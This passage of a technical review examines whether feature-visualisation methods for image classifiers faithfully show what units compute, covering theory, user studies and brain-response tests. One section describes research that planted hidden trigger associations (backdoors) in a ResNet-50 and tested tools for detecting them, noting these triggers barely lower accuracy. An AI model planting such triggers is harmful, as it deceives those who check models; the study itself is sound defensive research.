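Vis-Lens produced more realistic images than BrainACTIV for every brain region. When the aim was to raise activation, BrainACTIV achieved a larger rise in OFA, FFA and EBA, but Vis-Lens achieved a larger rise in three other regions, so greater realism doesn't always mean lower activation. When the aim was to lower activation, Vis-Lens did better in all seven regions, while BrainACTIV raised activation in four.

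Zhao and colleagues predicted these activations with another network rather than measuring them in a brain that saw the new pictures, so a picture that fools the predictor would count as a success. This loses the main advantage that generator searches share with pixel searches, which is that the finished image is tested on the unit itself. Zhao and colleagues also apply Vis-Lens to artificial units, whose responses can be measured with a single forward pass.

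## Why gradient methods are trusted more: the argument and its premises

Gradient methods are usually trusted more because any method that uses a learned decoder or generator can add something from its training images to a picture. Zhang and Zhu describe an up-convolutional network as an indirect way to illustrate the image behind a feature map. They write that, compared with gradient-based methods, it "cannot mathematically ensure that the visualization result exactly reflects actual representations in the CNN". They give no proof of this and cite no source.

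They list four works as gradient-based: Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, Mahendran and Vedaldi's layer inversion, the saliency maps and preferred images of Simonyan and colleagues, and guided backpropagation from *Striving for Simplicity*. They describe these methods as mainly using gradients to estimate the image that maximises a unit's score, but that description fits only Simonyan and colleagues' preferred images.

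The deconvnet's output is not a gradient, because the deconvnet uses a different rule for rectifiers than backpropagation does. There is still a case for including it among the gradient methods. Simonyan and colleagues compared it with backpropagation layer by layer and called its output "either equivalent or similar" to the gradient. They treat the gradient as the more general method, since it also works for fully connected layers.

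In another survey from 2018, Qin and colleagues prefer the up-convolutional network to gradient inversion for its image quality and speed. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because an image can be sharper and faster to produce but still less trustworthy.

### The argument in full

Zhang and Zhu don't explain why gradient methods should have a guarantee that up-convolutional networks lack. The strongest argument for their claim has three premises and a conclusion:

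1. A gradient method uses only the network under study.
2. A picture made only from that network shows what the network represents.
3. An up-convolutional picture also depends on a second model and on the images that trained it.
4. So only the gradient picture is guaranteed to show what the network represents.

The argument is appealing because it fits the simplest cases. Two laboratories with the same network and photograph will compute the same saliency map. If each trains its own decoder, they will get somewhat different pictures from the same activations, and the network under study does not determine which is better. A decoder can even produce colours absent from the features.

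### Which gradient methods use only the network?

The plain gradient requires only the network, a unit and an image. It does not depend on how the network represents its input, as *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows with two networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks have the same weights and compute the same function, but one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each gave identical maps for the two networks, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps.

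A one-pixel example shows how shifting the input scale can change the result of Integrated Gradients but not the gradient. Suppose a unit computes 2x + 1 from a pixel x between 0 and 1. If the scale is shifted so that x′ = x − 1, the same unit computes 2x′ + 3. The gradient is 2 on both scales. For a white pixel, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 on the original scale but 2 × (0 − 0) = 0 on the shifted one, because zero now stands for white. With a baseline that is black on both scales, it gives 2 both times. Integrated Gradients therefore depends on a baseline that the user has to choose, while the gradient needs none.

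*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* adds that these methods can disagree between networks with different weights, even if the networks make identical predictions for every input. This is true of guided backpropagation. It is not true of the plain gradient if "predictions" means the number being differentiated, because the gradient depends only on how that number varies with the image. Consider two ways to build the same unit:

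```
unit A = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)
unit B = ReLU(2·x1) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)
```

Units A and B have the same activation for every image, and for bright pixels both have the gradient (1, 1). In unit B, the first pixel's gradient of 1 is the sum of 2 from one route and −1 from another. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet discard the negative route, so they give (1, 1) for unit A but (2, 1) for unit B. This makes the first pixel look twice as important in B as in A, although it has the same effect on both activations.

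These methods use only the network and a photograph, but they add a rule chosen because it gave cleaner pictures. In an untrained network, that rule makes guided backpropagation approximately redraw the photograph.

Searches for a preferred image need other additions. Hadji and Wildes call activation maximisation "network-centric" because it uses the network's parameters and no additional data, unlike approaches that start from a dataset, such as the deconvnet. The description fits the bare search, but on a deep network it mostly produces noise.

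Layer inversion has the same problem, because many unnatural images produce the same network features as a photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, mention one exception, a network designed to separate natural images from unnatural ones, such as one trained to tell real images from generated ones. For an ordinary classifier, the search for a matching image needs an image prior.

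Some priors, such as those of MACO and VITAL, also use photographs. Even a hand-written penalty involves judgment, since Mahendran and Vedaldi set its weight partly by how easy the pictures were to interpret.

Premise 1 is therefore strictly true of the plain gradient. Among the works Zhang and Zhu list, this covers only the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues.

### What a perfect search would reveal

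If a search needed no prior and always found the image with the highest possible activation, premise 1 would hold for preferred images too. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) prove in *Don't trust your eyes* that premise 2 could still fail, because a function's highest and lowest points do not determine its other values.

Two functions of a single pixel between 0 and 1 illustrate the problem:

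| Pixel x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Activation x^20 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1 |

Both units respond most to a white pixel and least to a black one, with equal activations at each extreme, so a perfect search would produce identical pictures for them. But a light grey pixel with value 0.8 activates one unit strongly and the other hardly at all.

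Geirhos and colleagues take understanding a unit to mean being able to predict its activation for new images. In their setting, an observer receives the images with the unit's lowest and highest activations, along with both values, and may use any rule to predict its activation for other images.

Guessing the midpoint between a unit's maximum and minimum activations is never wrong by more than half the range. By the first theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit there is another with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The second theorem covers an easier task, predicting whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. No rule can guarantee that either, unless the unit's activation is constant.

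The proof uses two simple ramps. With a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, they are:

```
unit U = ReLU(2x − 1)         0 until x = 0.5, then rises to 1
unit V = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)     rises to 1 by x = 0.5, then stays at 1
```

At x = 0.5, U is 0 and V is 1, so any single guess misses one of them by at least 0.5. Because of the flat parts, each unit reaches one of its extremes at many points. Tilting the flat parts slightly would leave each unit with one lowest and one highest point and hardly change the error.

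It does not help to know that the unit belongs to a neural network, since each ramp needs only one rectifier, or that the activation never falls as the pixel gets brighter, since that is true of both ramps. For convex units, whose graphs curve upwards like that of x^20, Geirhos and colleagues prove a smaller unavoidable error, a quarter of the range.

A limit on how steeply the activation can change helps only if it is strict. If the slope can never exceed 1, the only function that rises from 0 to 1 across the range is x itself, so the observer can rule out x^20. If the slope can reach 2, both U and V are possible again. Real networks probably have some steep slopes, since image changes too faint for people to see can alter a classification.

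Even a weighted sum is not always safe once there are two pixels. Take these two units, again with pixels between 0 and 1:

| Unit | Image (1, 0) | Image (0, 1) | Image (1, 1) | Image (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.1 + 0.9x1 − 0.1x2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D = 0.9 + 0.1x1 − 0.9x2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

C depends mostly on the first pixel and D mostly on the second, but because the pixel values are limited, both have their maximum at (1, 0) and their minimum at (0, 1). Geirhos and colleagues point out that without such limits the preferred image of a weighted sum would be proportional to its weights, and that a penalty could also make the image informative. If the search limited the norm of the image instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, it would return multiples of (0.9, −0.1) for C and (0.1, −0.9) for D. An added restriction can therefore make a picture more informative about the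 unit, which contradicts a premise of the argument for gradient methods.

The plain gradient would also distinguish C from D at any image. The theorems concern searches for extremes and do not apply to saliency maps, which are limited because they describe the unit only near one image.

Showing the photographs that most activate a unit has the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly, even close to those points, so their argument also applies to photographs.

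### How much does a worst case matter?

The theorems prove that a misleading unit can exist, but training may rarely produce one. Trained units may have enough in common for a person to guess correctly what a unit responds to from its preferred image, and in experiments people predict some activations better than chance.

Geirhos and colleagues accept those results and see no contradiction. A person's way of interpreting pictures can suit a particular unit, but for each such unit there is another with the same extremes that the person would misinterpret. They know of no way to tell these units apart in advance. They add that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily learn, not contrived ones. How often training does learn them is unknown, and they expect that finding out would require solving large problems in learning theory.

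The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee, which would have to hold in the worst case, but they don't establish how reliable the pictures usually are. Geirhos and colleagues did produce the failure deliberately, by altering networks so that units kept their normal responses to photographs while the units' preferred images showed something unrelated.

The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues used 84 units of Inception-V1. An earlier study had measured how well people could tell photographs that strongly activated each of these units from ones that activated it weakly. For each unit, Geirhos and colleagues started searches from the 20 photographs that activated it most and measured the angle between successive gradients. A small angle means the unit behaves almost like a weighted sum along the search path.

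Units with smaller angles at the start of the search were easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The relationship weakened when all 512 steps were included, and another measure of the path's straightness showed no relationship to interpretability (0.02). The paper describes the evidence as preliminary, and it gives little support to the idea that trained units are simple enough for their extremes to describe them.

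### Class scores that change while predictions stay the same

A different objection applies to the plain gradient. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show that the gradient of a class score can change arbitrarily without any change in the network's predictions. The softmax uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same function of the image to every score can change their gradients without changing the probabilities.

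For example, let a classifier with two classes compute its scores from two pixels, and add 5·x2 − 2·x1 to both:

| Network | Cat score | Dog score | Difference | Gradient of the cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2·x1 | x1 | x1 | (2, 0) |
| Altered | 5·x2 | 5·x2 − x1 | x1 | (0, 5) |

The probabilities are the same for every image and depend only on the first pixel. But the saliency map for "cat" moves entirely from the first pixel to the second, which does not affect the classification.

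This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the map to explain a classification, and Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that it is best not to use score gradients for that purpose. The gradients of the loss (the error that training reduces) and of the difference between two scores stay the same.

Despite this result, the gradient still correctly describes the unit itself. The altered cat unit computes 5·x2, so its gradient is (0, 5). Any change to the network that alters the gradient of an activation at some image also alters the activation on nearby images. This makes it a different unit, even if later layers cancel out the difference.

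But the two units may be almost indistinguishable in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a small, rapid ripple, ε·sin(m·x), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. The same arithmetic applies to an activation, so two units could agree to within 0.001 on every image and have completely different saliency maps, both of them exact. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that a milder form of this behaviour causes the speckle in saliency maps.

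If score gradients can be arbitrary, it is surprising that they look meaningful in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest explaining this by interpreting a classifier's scores as an implicit model of what images of each class look like, in which more probable images have higher scores. Activation maximisation then finds an image that is especially probable under this implicit model. The image may reveal more about the implicit model than about how the network separates the classes.

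The researchers tested this on an 18-layer ResNet with CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They gave one version extra training, called score-matching, to bring the implicit model closer to real images, trained another to push it further away, and penalized large gradients in a third. They then searched for images with high class scores and used a separately trained classifier to identify them.

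| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Away from real images | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The accuracies differ by less than 6 percentage points, but the share of recognisable pictures ranges from 16% to 80%. The version with the most recognisable pictures was slightly less accurate than the standard one. So a clear picture of a class is poor evidence of how well the network classifies, even when the picture was made without a second model.

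### Does a second model rule out a guarantee?

Premise 3 is correct. A learned decoder's output is, in Shu's words, "jointly determined" by the features and by the decoder's architecture and data. But it does not follow that the picture has no guarantee, because that would also require the false premise that depending on a second model rules out every guarantee.

After training, a decoder's weights are fixed, so even a badly trained decoder always produces the same picture from the same activations. If its pictures for two photographs differ, the activations must differ too. This is why the apples are better evidence than the colours in the HOG pictures. A decoder might colour a single apple red because of what it learned in training, but it could not give three versions of one apple their correct colours unless their class scores differed.

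The converse does not hold, since a decoder can ignore a difference between activations and produce the same picture for both.

The other guarantee is that an ideal decoder returns the expected pre-image. Dosovitskiy and Brox's proof also covers features that vary randomly for the same image. The guarantee is a mathematical result, like the formula for a gradient, but a trained decoder only approximates the ideal.

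A test on new photographs limits how poor the approximation can be. The squared error is the spread of the possible images plus the decoder's distance from their average. Neither part can be negative, so neither can exceed the total. A small error on a large set of new photographs therefore shows both that the activations leave little about such photographs undetermined and that the decoder is close to the ideal, while a large error shows neither.

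Squared error can be a poor measure of what matters in an image. In their paper on perceptual similarity, Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of a pattern of black and white stripes. A plain grey image is half as far from the pattern as a copy of the pattern shifted by one stripe. If a layer encodes the presence of stripes but not where they start, the expected pre-image is grey, so a decoder that correctly produced this average would show a viewer no stripes.

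Training with a different measure of error can preserve the stripes, but the guarantee about averages no longer applies. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained networks to compress and reconstruct images, some with squared error and others with a loss that also compares features and penalises unrealistic images. The second loss raised the pixel error from 15.3% to 19.8% or 21.5%, depending on the network that supplied the features. The pictures kept more texture and looked less blurry.

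Using a second model doesn't necessarily make a picture less accurate either. With the CIFAR-100 networks described above, Srinivas and Fleuret set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average pixel value and measured how well the standard network still classified the result. Maps from the network trained with score-matching, and from the one trained with a penalty on gradients, identified dispensable pixels better than the standard network's own maps did. A map made from another network can therefore be a better guide to the network under study than a map made from that network alone, though this might not hold for less similar models, since these networks shared an architecture and a dataset.

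### Three different guarantees

The phrase "exactly reflects actual representations" could refer to any of three guarantees:

- The method correctly computes a defined property of the unit or layer.
- The picture passes a re-encoding check, meaning that it produces the intended activations when someone runs it through the network.
- The picture allows someone to predict how the unit or layer responds to other images.

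A picture can have one of these properties without the others. For the saturated unit min(1, x) at x = 2, the gradient of zero is correct, but it does not predict the fall in activation when the pixel turns black. A white pixel passes the re-encoding check for the unit x^20 with the highest possible activation, but it does not show how the unit responds to light grey.

Zhang and Zhu's comparison is most plausible for the first guarantee, because a plain gradient is exact and a decoder's average is approximate. It does not extend to the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. Both methods correctly implement their own rules, but no one has identified a property of the unit that their results measure in general.

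The re-encoding check favours gradient searches because they optimise for it directly, although no theorem guarantees in advance that they will pass. Anyone can apply the same check to a decoder's picture by running it through the network, but even an ideal decoder can fail, as in the example of |x|.

No method has the third guarantee, that of prediction, beyond tiny changes to a single image, although most people want prediction from a picture of a unit.

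| Method | Correctly computes a defined property? | Passes a re-encoding check? | Guaranteed to predict responses to other images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Yes, the exact gradient at one image, shown without its signs | Not applicable, because the map is not meant as an input | No; the signed gradient does so only for tiny changes to the same image |
| Deconvnet and guided backpropagation | No, the result is not a gradient | Not applicable, because there is no target activation | No |
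| Activation maximisation | At best a local maximum, which depends on the prior | Measurable exactly for each picture | No, not even with a perfect search |
| Search through a learned generator | At best a local maximum among the images that the generator can make | Measurable exactly for each picture | No |
| Layer inversion by gradient | One of many images with similar activations | Measurable exactly for each picture | No |
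| Up-convolutional reconstruction | Approximately, the average of the photographs that give the activations | Measurable, but even an ideal decoder can fail | No |

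## Experiments on whether the pictures predict what units do

The pictures may usually be a good guide to a unit's response to new images, even without a guarantee, and experiments can measure how good. In tests, preferred images made by gradient search help people predict a unit's activations. Photographs that strongly activate the same unit help about as much in one kind of test and considerably more in another.

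### Do preferred images activate the same units as photographs?

Geirhos and colleagues had shown that someone can alter a network so that its pictures no longer reflect its behaviour. To find out whether something similar happens in ordinary networks, they devised a check that needs no human judges. If an image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units across the layers as photographs of cats do.

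They tested class units in the last layer of Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and generated ten preferred images for each with Olah and colleagues' method. For every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations of two images, using three kinds of pairs:

- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- a photograph and a preferred image of the same class

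They used only photographs that the network classified correctly. Comparing all pairs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they compared a sample.

Even unrelated photographs have correlated activations, so Geirhos and colleagues rescaled the results:

```
                    preferred-image pairs − different-class pairs
scaled similarity = ---------------------------------------------
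                       same-class pairs − different-class pairs
```

Suppose the average correlation in some layer is 0.30 for photographs of the same class, 0.20 for photographs of different classes and 0.22 for a photograph and a preferred image. The scaled similarity is then (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2. A value of 1 means that preferred images of cats resemble cat photographs as much as cat photographs resemble each other. A value of 0 means that preferred images of cats resemble cat photographs no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

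The scaled similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a preferred image may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but argue that the two should be similar in the layers that respond to object parts. They conclude that preferred images do not explain how networks process photographs.

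That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. The correlation weights every unit in a layer equally, including units that have no effect on the class score. A preferred image of a cat would therefore score lower if it left out the sofa and the carpet, even though one reason to use a search is to leave such things out.

The correlation also depends on where in the image a pattern appears. If a feature map has the values (5, 0, 0, 0) for one image and (0, 0, 0, 5) for another, the filter responded equally strongly to the same pattern in both, but the rank correlation is −0.33. Two photographs of the same class can also differ this way, but photographs usually have one main subject near the centre, whereas preferred images often repeat a motif throughout.

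Geirhos and colleagues chose last-layer units because each has a known correct answer. The "cat" unit, for example, should respond to cats. But people mostly need pictures for inner units, which have unknown purposes and fewer layers beneath them. The test also covers only one network and one search method. A low score suggests that a preferred image produces its activation in an unusual way, but it doesn't show that someone who looks at the image will make wrong predictions. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using preferred images to form hypotheses about a unit, not to confirm them.

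### Choosing between two photographs

Someone who understands a unit should be able to tell which of two new images activates it more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) based an experiment on this idea in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw one photograph that activated a feature map of Inception-V1 very strongly and another that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one with the stronger activation.

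In the main version, the screen also showed nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. These were either synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method or photographs from ImageNet. A control condition had no references. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23. The ranges in the table are two standard errors.

| Experiment and reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
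|---|---|---|
| First, nine high and nine low | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, nine high and nine low | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, a single high one | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Guessing would give 50%, and participants without references came close to that, so the synthetic images do contain information about the feature maps. But Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better than the synthetic images. In the first experiment, when participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident.

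The score for synthetic images was ten percentage points lower in the second experiment, while the score for photographs hardly changed. The size of the photographs' advantage is therefore uncertain, but they did better in most layers. They also did better both among participants who knew about convolutional networks and among those who did not, and they kept their advantage for feature maps that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret.

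The scores are close to the best people can achieve because Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range, so a participant with only a rough idea of the feature map could often choose correctly. Feature maps with clear object parts or shapes seemed easiest. For others, the researchers could not explain how participants had found the right answer.

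Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the low similarity in their activation test could explain why photographs were more helpful. This is possible, but nobody has shown that synthetic images mislead people most about the units with the lowest similarity. The activation test covered class units, while the participants judged feature maps inside the network.

### What photographs can and cannot show

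Photographs that strongly activate a unit are a hard baseline for any visualisation method to beat. They require only a collection of images to run through the network, with no search, penalty or second network. They also show a pattern as it appears in other photographs, and nine of them can show several patterns that activate the same unit.

Reference photographs have a further advantage in Borowski and colleagues' task because the correct answer is also a strongly activating photograph. If all nine reference photographs show birds on grass, and one test photograph does too while the other shows a car park, the participant can choose correctly by matching the overall scene, without knowing whether the unit responds to the bird or the grass.

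Borowski and colleagues considered the objection that using photographs in the test is unfair. They replied that explanations are mainly needed for a network's behaviour on natural images. That justifies using photographs, but the task still can't test Olah and colleagues' claim that a search separates causes from coincidences.

Photographs also cannot show a pattern missing from the collection, and Xiao and Kreiman's searches usually found images that activated a unit more strongly than any available photograph. Strongly activating photographs, like preferred images, give little information about how a unit responds to less typical images.

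### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn what causes an activation. They replaced the two photographs with two copies of the same photograph and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each copy with the average colour of the pixels beneath. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

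In the bird-on-grass example, one square might hide the bird and the other a patch of grass. Recognising the scene no longer helps, because both copies show it.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested 18 units of Inception-V1 from nine layers. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and used the answers of 50 people for each of five conditions:

- **Synthetic:** nine preferred images made with Olah and colleagues' method.
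- **Natural:** nine strongly activating photographs.
- **Mixed:** five photographs and four synthetic images.
- **Blurred:** nine photographs, each with everything blurred except the most important patch.
- **None:** no reference images.

They also calculated how well simple rules would do without any references. One rule picks the copy that hides less of the main object. Another picks the copy whose square covers the less varied area, such as blue sky.

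| How the choice is made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Participants without references | 60 ± 3% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63 ± 1% |
| Rule: keep the more varied area visible | 63% |
| Participants with synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Participants with natural, mixed or blurred references | 66–67% |

Participants did better with any of the four kinds of reference than with none, but the differences between the four were not significant. Synthetic images had no measurable advantage over the other kinds, although the task should have suited them. Participants who saw them did only about four percentage points better than a rule that ignores the unit.

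Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. But the task may have been too hard to reveal small differences, since even the blurred photographs, which practically mark the relevant part of each reference image, helped no more than ordinary photographs. A fixed square can also miss part of the pattern that activates a unit, or cover other things.

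Scores varied more between units than between kinds of reference. For most units, participants scored close to chance or a little above it, and for one they scored clearly below. They did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. The average of 67% therefore combines a few units that people can predict well with many that they can hardly predict.

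Fel and colleagues found another problem when they adapted the task for 191 participants. The covering square often landed on the background, which made the choice trivial. Participants can score well on such a test by assuming that objects matter more than backgrounds, so the condition without references is essential.

### Larger networks and newer pictures

All these results concern one network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret if they have enough units for each pattern to have its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using Borowski and colleagues' task on nine networks. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million labelled ones.

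More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. With photographs as references, participants answered about 80% of the questions correctly for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. They did worse on units from ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on units from GoogLeNet, although those two networks classify images far more accurately. Neither more weights nor more training images made individual units easier to predict.

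Photographs again helped more than synthetic images in every network for which Zimmermann and colleagues used both. They made no synthetic images for the vision transformers because they considered no existing method well justified.

The more accurate networks tended to have less helpful synthetic images. This may be partly because researchers had developed the search method on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by stopping each search at a comparable level of activation and adjusting the reward for variety to suit each network. But they kept the rest of the method, which may still favour GoogLeNet.

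Synthetic images were much more helpful for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny changes to its input than for the ordinary version. This fits the suspected link between noisy searches and adversarial examples. Even for the more resistant version, photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images.

The score of 80% also depended on using test photographs from the extremes of the activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, performance fell dramatically. People who can recognise what a unit responds to most strongly may therefore be unable to predict its response to an ordinary image.

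Newer methods make clearer pictures, but a clearer picture does not necessarily predict better what a unit does. In Görgün and colleagues' user study of VITAL, participants rated how well pictures of class units matched the class name and how well pictures of inner units matched the photographs that activate those units most. They also described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. Participants' descriptions of its pictures were closer in meaning to the correct class than their descriptions of other methods' pictures, with a median similarity score more than 0.2 higher.

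The free descriptions are the most convincing of these results, because participants had no label or photograph to guide them. VITAL had a built-in advantage for inner units, because it generates its pictures from patches that strongly activate the unit, and participants compared the pictures with such patches. None of the three tasks required participants to make a prediction about a new image. Görgün and colleagues ran a separate multiple-choice study, in which VITAL again did best.

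None of these studies includes pictures from an up-convolutional decoder. They compare gradient searches with photographs or with each other, so they can't directly test Zhang and Zhu's claim that gradient methods deserve more trust than decoders. A decoder would also need a different test, because it shows what a whole layer retains about an image. For a fair test, researchers might ask people to judge from the decoder's pictures which details of a photograph a layer preserves, then check their answers with a classifier trained on the layer's activations.

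### Finding planted associations

Researchers rarely know what a unit really responds to, so they cannot mark a picture as right or wrong. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, got round this by planting 12 associations in a ResNet-50. They continued its training with a small number of altered or deliberately mislabelled images until certain triggers led to a wrong class. The associations were of three types:

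| Type | Example of a trigger | Class it leads to | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Image redrawn in another style | Elephant skin | Ice cream | 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | A fork | Cicada | 30.8% |

For half of the patches and styles, the trigger worked only in images of one class. For example, adding a green star to an image of a wallet made the network label it an orangutan. The planted associations lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 2.9 percentage points, so someone who checked just overall accuracy could easily miss them.

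Photographs lose their main advantage in this task. A collection without the smiley emoji cannot show that the "bullfrog" unit responds to it, but a search can construct that trigger using only the network.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 methods that mark important regions in a given image. They supplied images that already contained the trigger patch and measured how well each map matched its position. Most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector, even though they only had to mark a trigger that was already in the image. Like the randomisation tests, this result shows that some maps depend heavily on the image's edges.

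They then compared seven ways of generating images without access to the trigger, according to how much the images helped people to identify it. Most of these were searches without a trained image generator:

- Four were forms of activation maximisation. They visualised either the class unit or the inner units that raised its score most. One pair used Olah and colleagues' Fourier waves, and the other used a pattern-producing network to draw the image.
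- An adversarial patch is a small image that the search adjusts while pasting it at random positions into different photographs, until it makes the network choose the target class.
- TABOR, a method for detecting planted triggers, also looks for a small change that leads to the target class, with penalties on its size.
- Robust feature-level adversaries are patches too, but the search changes the inner activations of a trained image generator instead of the pixels.

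Casper and colleagues made 100 images per association with each method and kept the ten that best met the search's objective. The generator-based patches did best on average across the 12 associations, but all the methods left much room for improvement.

This result is evidence that using a second model does not necessarily make a picture less trustworthy. The correct answer was known here, and the pictures made with a trained generator were more useful for finding it. The fairest comparison is between the generator method and the ordinary adversarial patch, because both paste patches into photographs and differ mainly in whether the search adjusts pixels or a generator. The activation-maximisation methods had the different task of filling a whole image.

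The triggers may also have favoured the generator. Casper and colleagues chose things that most people would recognise, such as a strawberry, a clownfish or a donut, and a trained generator is good at making recognisable things. The pixel search might have done better if the trigger had been a faint texture, just as DeePSim did better than BigGAN in the early visual areas of Wang and Ponce's monkeys. Planted associations also tend to be unusually strong, so ordinary preferences may be harder to find.

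Casper and colleagues added two methods. One adjusts the generator itself so that it can produce many different patches quickly. The other, SNAFUE, looks for natural images that cause the wrong classification when pasted into a photograph. They wanted natural images because a generated patch may look like a strawberry but affect the network through a pattern that people don't notice. A person can then name strawberries as the trigger, and be right, even though the patch's resemblance to a strawberry isn't what affects the network.

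### Testing predicted images on brains

Ponce and colleagues used neurons' responses to guide the image search. Researchers can instead build a network that predicts a neuron's responses, search by gradient for the image with the highest predicted response, and test the prediction by showing that image to the animal. If the network predicts responses to unusual images poorly, the search is likely to select an image for which the prediction is wrong, and the neuron will not respond as expected.

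In 2019, Walker, Sinz and colleagues used this approach on the primary visual cortex of mice (*Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*), and Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used it on V4, an intermediate visual area, in macaques. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) reports that Bashivan and colleagues based their predictions on a single layer of an artificial network, and that the resulting images drove the recorded neurons. A gradient search through one system can therefore produce an image that works on another.

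Shinkle and Lescroart extended the approach to people, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. They ran film clips through Inception V3 and reduced its activations to about 78,000 numbers per frame. They fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to each voxel's response in people who had watched the clips. The weights act as an extra layer on top of the network, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of a voxel's predicted response with respect to the pixels.

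The search started from random noise and ran for 2,500 steps. It used Olah and colleagues' Fourier waves and made random changes to the image. It produced eyes and mouths for voxels in areas that respond to faces, and patches of high contrast for voxels in the early area V2, in the part of the visual field those voxels cover. Shinkle and Lescroart judged these matches by eye.

They then made images for five whole regions and showed them to people in a scanner. Two people took part in the first test. For the second, they based the images on the average predicted response of four people and showed the images to four others. The table shows whether each region responded significantly more to the images made for it than to those made for the other regions.

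| Region | Responds mainly to | First person | Second person | Four new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Simple visual patterns | No | No | Yes |
| LO | Objects | No | No | No |
| FFA | Faces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EBA | Bodies | Yes | No | Yes |
| RSC | Scenes | Yes | No | No |

Only the face area gave a significant result every time. In the first test, both people had higher responses to the matching images in four of the five regions, but many of the differences were not significant. The second test is stronger evidence because the images worked for people whose brain data had not been used to make them.

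Success is easier to achieve for a whole region than for one unit. An image made for the face area has to contain something face-like, but the test cannot reveal which details of the face matter. The test compared each region's images with images made for other regions, so it shows that the images are selective, but not that those made for the face area activate it more than photographs of faces would.

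### A search on a model of the brain

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used much the same search on an artificial network that predicts fMRI responses at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain from the activations of a video network. They wanted to know whether this model had learned what different brain areas respond to. They did not measure a brain, so their results are evidence about the model.

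For each of seven regions, they searched from five random starts for images that raised the region's predicted response and lowered the average response elsewhere. From V1 to V4, the patterns in the images became larger and more organised, as neuroscientists would expect. Images for the face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. For an area that responds to motion, the search produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although it could only make still images.

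The predicted responses of the face area to different images were:

| Image | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Image from the search | 0.339 |

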